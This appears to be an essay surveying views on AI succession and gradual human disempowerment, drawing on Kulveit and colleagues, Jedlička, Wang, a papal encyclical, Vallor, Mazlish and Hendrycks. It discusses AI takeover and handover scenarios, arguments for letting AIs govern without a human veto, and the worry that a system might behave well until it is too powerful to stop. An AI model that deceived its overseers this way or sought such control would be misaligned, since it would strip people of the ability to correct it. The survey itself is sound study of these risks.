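| A feared successor (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Only until someone builds it | No, because its goals would differ from theirs | No, because nobody can read its goals from its numbers | Not to the machine, which would have no reason to care |
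| Handover (Alexander, Bentham's Bulldog) | They choose to hand over, but cause little afterwards | No, because AIs would decide better | Partly, because AIs may see what they cannot | Yes, because the AIs are there to serve them |
| Social technology (Farrell, Shalizi) | Yes, because models draw on what they write and do | Some do, because summaries give power to whoever controls them | Partly, because every summary leaves things out | Yes, but people with unusual cases often lose out |
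| A society of people and machines (Evans, Weyl) | Yes, because they belong to it | Jointly, if their roles carry real powers | Partly, because no member sees the whole | Yes, if its institutions protect them |

Under the first three views, people would no longer be in charge, and the views differ on whether that is bad. The last two look better for people, but a practice can continue while the people in it lose their influence. The Roman Senate, for example, went on meeting for centuries after Augustus took control, with many of the old offices and procedures, while emperors made the important decisions.

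### When nobody needs people

Jan Kulveit, who has also tried to explain why successionism spreads, thinks something similar could happen to everybody. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) first explains why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems need people to work at all. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, but is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

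In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms produce coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because firms need their work. If AI does that work instead, people lose their wages, and firms have less reason to produce what people want.

Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. They point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is a partial exception. It remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil, but it was already one when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens to run nearly everything else.

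An invented example shows how a government's incentives could change without anyone turning against people. Suppose it can move money from schools to data centres. This would make people 10 per cent less productive, but the extra computing would add 2 per cent to the economy. If s is the share of output that comes from people's work, then

change in output = 2% − (10% × s)

When s is 60 per cent, closing the schools shrinks the economy by 4 per cent, so even a government interested only in revenue keeps them open. When s is 10 per cent, closing them makes the economy grow by 1 per cent, so the same government closes them. The decision changes when s falls below 20 per cent, which can happen without any dramatic event.

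Several pressures lower s. A company can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing, while training a person takes years. Governments tax and regulate the employment of people much more heavily than the use of AI. Young people may also stop preparing for jobs they expect machines to take, which would leave fewer skilled people and make machines harder to do without. The graduate students in the MIT survey who said they had become less likely to stay in mathematics may be an early example.

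Culture has also depended on people to sustain it. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them, which limited the damage. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harmed.

The usual remedy for lost wages is to tax the AI companies and pay everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. People would depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes. The companies could also use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

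The process in this account could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. It would not require a break in Roden's sense either. For example, an economy that still needed 10,000 chip engineers would depend on the human system, but the other eight billion people would have very little to bargain with.

### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds the people in this story strangely passive. He draws on the common sociological point that people act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Workers who expect AI to ruin them may likewise organise long before it could.

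Jedlička also complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up disempowerment but none that would slow it down. They speak of a global outcome, although the European Union, China and the United States already govern AI quite differently. He expects conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their independence to it. Affection could also create loyalists, and he cites an experiment in which children took only days to form strong bonds with robots that could not speak.

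He calls one possible result a "social singularity", the point at which people's expectation of superintelligence becomes powerful enough to redirect AI, perhaps before anyone has built a superintelligence. Forecasting superintelligence could then prevent it. There are small signs of such a reaction, though they are still far from redirecting the industry. According to Common Dreams, two members of Congress introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence, and in November protesters in London held a March Against AI Extinction.

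Jedlička is right that the path is unlikely to be smooth, but conflict does not guarantee that people regain their influence. He mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. British workers won much more later in the century, partly through strikes, which worked because factories could not run without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of power.

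So the timing of resistance matters a great deal. As a rough guide, a strike stops

(share of output that needs people) × (share of people who refuse to work)

A society that waits until nearly everyone is angry may miss its best chance to act, because the effect of a strike depends on how much of the economy still needs people as well as how many of them would join. Suppose that at first 60 per cent of output needs people, but only 5 per cent of them are angry enough to strike. A strike then stops 3 per cent of the economy. Later both figures are 30 per cent, and a strike stops 9 per cent. Later still, 80 per cent would strike, but only 5 per cent of output needs them, so a strike stops 4 per cent. These numbers are invented, and a few power station workers could stop far more than their share. People can also vote, which requires no bargaining power unless the government ignores the result.

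A country that protected its workers could give others an example to copy. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a country would fall behind, leaving the strongest economies where people have the least influence. Rich countries have kept very different welfare systems through decades of competition, which gives some reason for optimism, but all of them needed their workers during that time.

The two sides are closer than Jedlička's criticism suggests. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene and wrote partly to persuade them to do so, so a successful backlash would not prove their warning wrong. Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual pattern for years before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He offers no way to tell which outcome is likely.

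### Living well without deciding

If the process runs its course and goes well, the result is what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment". People are wealthy, crime is low and elections take place on schedule, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Human art might flourish too. Kulveit and colleagues compare the situation with that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

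If people's income tripled while the economy grew to 300 times its current size, their share of it would fall from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. Nearly all production would then serve purposes other than theirs. AI would have succeeded humanity in its leading role, even though humanity had not gone extinct.

Some people would gladly accept a handover to AIs. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so most individuals would lose very little direct influence, and they might gain decades of healthy life. They could still choose their friends, their work and where to live. Supporters of handover could also argue that a government of well-meaning AIs might listen to ordinary people more carefully than current governments do.

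Voters can remove a government together, though none can do it alone, and politicians behave better because they know this. Without that power, people's comfort would depend on the AIs remaining kind, or on somebody keeping them so. It would also depend on prices, because if an AI company could earn more from a field than families could pay for its food, the field would go to the company in an ordinary market. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "absolute disempowerment" for when people can no longer afford what they need, even though the economy is booming.

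Owning shares in the AI companies might protect people for a while. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership is not enough, because England's landed aristocrats started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocratic families remained rich for generations because the courts went on protecting their property. The protection that AI shares offered would likewise depend heavily on who ran the courts.

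Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, rejected this kind of future on 22 November 2026, two days after the announcement of the Riemann proof. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He wants technology that gives all humans more agency. He also finds it hard to imagine people controlling AI that improves itself without limits, or a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are in every field. These remarks imply that somebody has to limit what companies build.

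Wang did not name a limit in that post. In a follow-up reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said that Mark Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, including Meta's, to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people and customers rather than to AI that improves itself. The proposal, which also suits Meta's business, would still leave room for a lot of self-improvement. If a laboratory reserved a tenth of its computing power for self-improvement, and its effective computing power grew tenfold in a year, that tenth would then equal everything it has today. Serving customers also spreads AI into more jobs and decisions, so the proposal might reduce the risk of an intelligence explosion while speeding up gradual disempowerment.

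Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to. Fithian would stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate with China to make the halt international. His criticism is fair. Still, Wang called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. Many of the researchers Jasmine Sun interviewed treated it as inevitable.

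### Dignity, tasks and an open future

Pope Leo XIV addressed the same technology in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a letter setting out Church teaching) on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI (Vatican, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on workers in the Industrial Revolution. *Rerum Novarum* argued that a worker's agreement to a wage does not make it fair, since a poor person may have no real choice, and it defended workers' right to form associations.

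In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God made them in his image. Their dignity therefore doesn't depend on how clever or useful they are, and a person whom no employer needs has as much of it as before. On this view, people would still count morally even if they no longer caused, directed or understood very much, and a machine could not earn the right to replace them by being more capable.

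Many people do not share the religious premise, but human rights law supports a similar conclusion without it, since it protects newborn babies as well as professors. Neither approach can make anyone respect that dignity, but the Church has about 1.4 billion members, so it is one of the few organisations that could produce the sort of collective response Jedlička expects.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, criticizes the comparison that makes people look inferior. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she recalls asking Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, in 2023 how a system without empathy or conscious reflection could be superhuman just because it solved problems faster. He replied by asking whether she thought her brain was not a machine. She concluded that they disagreed more about human beings than about AI.

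Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, and OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence by "economically valuable work". Vallor objects that much of life is not a task. Someone who plays with a child to find the most efficient solution has misunderstood what playing is. The same objection applies to defining superintelligence by intellectual work, because a machine could meet that definition without doing most of what people value in their own lives.

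This objection is useful because it separates what people are worth from what they can sell. If people accepted that their intelligence consisted of the work a market would pay for, they might regard a machine that did the work better as their natural replacement. The objection would not stop anyone from losing a job, and Vallor does not deny that AI can do harm.

Vallor does not defend a fixed idea of the human either. She takes the idea of "autofabrication" from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. A review of her 2024 book *The AI Mirror* in Stanford Social Innovation Review explains it as the task of creating ourselves. Technology has always been part of this task. She told New Humanist (2024) that the human future is always open, and that people have repeatedly remade themselves by doing things they had never done before. Her main fear is that AI trained on the past will reflect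 it, so a society that lets AI plan its future will stay on its present course.

Part of this argument is out of date. In the interview, Vallor said that models only mirror common patterns, and gave the example of models proposing elaborate plans for taking a single goat across a river. The proofs of 2026 show that a model trained on the past can do more than repeat it. But people could stop making themselves even if AI were highly original. If a machine devised a new way to live and everybody had to adopt it, people would not have made that future themselves.

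An open future also raises a difficulty for Vallor, because people who want to merge with machines can say that they are remaking themselves too. Her view gives no obvious reason to forbid this, but it does suggest asking whether people are choosing the change or whether an employer, a state or an AI has left them no alternative. In the same interview, she pointed out that institutions often take power away from people by deciding to replace them with AI. She mentioned Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise" (1955), in which nobody needs to vote because a computer questions one ordinary man and works out from his answers how the whole country would have voted.

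The historian Bruce Mazlish would give up the distinction that Vallor and the Pope want to keep. In *The Fourth Discontinuity* (1993), he uses "discontinuity" to mean a supposed gap between people and everything else, not a break in history. In Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, Copernicus removed the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed people among the animals, and Freud uncovered the unconscious. With each discovery, people lost a claim to be special. For Mazlish, the gap between people and machines is the next to disappear.

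According to Publishers Weekly, *The Fourth Discontinuity* argues that people differ from machines only in degree. It predicts that people will grow more mechanical in body and mind and become something like a new species, "Homo comboticus", which will replace "precomputer Man". Computerised robots might also become a new species. The book therefore combines both kinds of posthuman future that Torres distinguishes.

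The Kirkus reviewer ultimately found the book unconvincing, and there are good reasons to doubt the pattern. Three boundaries are too few to establish a law, and psychologists have since rejected much of Freud's theory. More importantly, the earlier discoveries, such as that the Earth moves round the Sun, changed what people believed about themselves but didn't reduce their power over their own affairs. A difference in degree can also matter, as it does between an adult and a child. Even if Mazlish is right about what people are made of, they could still insist on directing what happens to them.

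### What to do now

The recommendations differ most over whether to build superintelligence at all. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban. Faggella wants governments to coordinate so that any successor is worth having. Sutton thinks succession will happen anyway, but wants change to be voluntary. Bentham's Bulldog would let AIs take over once they had proved trustworthy in smaller matters.

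People who expect continuity focus on institutions. Farrell and Shalizi want researchers to find out who gains and who loses from AI, so that governments can step in, as Illinois did with grain. Evans and Weyl would give agents defined roles that check one another, and keep permanent records of the decisions those agents make for governments.

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure how much influence people are losing. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. They would also tax income from AI, require human oversight of critical decisions, and develop AI delegates to represent ordinary people. They expect limits on AI to be temporary, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more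 profit it costs them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence altogether.

Vallor recommends giving machines the work that drains people, such as filling in tax forms and cleaning up polluted places, and keeping the work that makes life worth living. She would make tax relief for corporations depend on how they affect health, social trust and human development. She takes encouragement from the philosopher Albert Borgmann's observation that people took up cooking with new enthusiasm after the microwave had made it unnecessary. Work that people do out of enthusiasm may not earn them a living, so this approach works best for those who have another income.

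Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks control cannot be the only protection, because an AI that obeys only under compulsion has no reason to stay loyal once the compulsion fails. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an AI should care about others to the extent that they carry part of its identity. It would try to maximise

S = Σ c · w

where w is how well each person or AI is doing and c, between 0 and 1, is how closely they are connected to it. Connection depends on shared information, with the credit for each piece divided equally among everyone who carries it. A long friendship or a joint project would therefore give the AI a selfish reason to look after the person it shared them with.

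Suppose an AI's identity contains 100 units of information, including 10 units of memories that it shares with only one user. The two split the credit equally, so the user gets 5 units and c = 0.05. If the AI then makes eight more copies of itself, ten carriers share those memories, so the user gets 1 unit and c drops to 0.01. A person who has never used the AI shares almost nothing with it except common knowledge that millions of others also carry, so c is close to zero. Hendrycks offers the formula only as a starting point, and it would need substantial changes before the poorest people, who have the least contact with AI, could rely on it.

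Despite these differences, most of the recommendations call for better evidence about what AI systems are doing before people depend on them further, from trial periods, public records or measures of lost influence. They also need somebody outside the AI companies who can act on that evidence by refusing permission, changing the rules or stopping a system. Effective accelerationists are the clearest exception, since they want AI development to go faster. Yudkowsky and Soares would consider records and trial periods far too little on their own, because a system could behave well until it was too powerful to stop.

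The agreement would probably end if AIs passed every test for ten years. Bentham's Bulldog would then be ready to let them govern without a human veto. Vallor would still have a reason to refuse, since people who let even an excellent machine choose their future would no longer be making it themselves.
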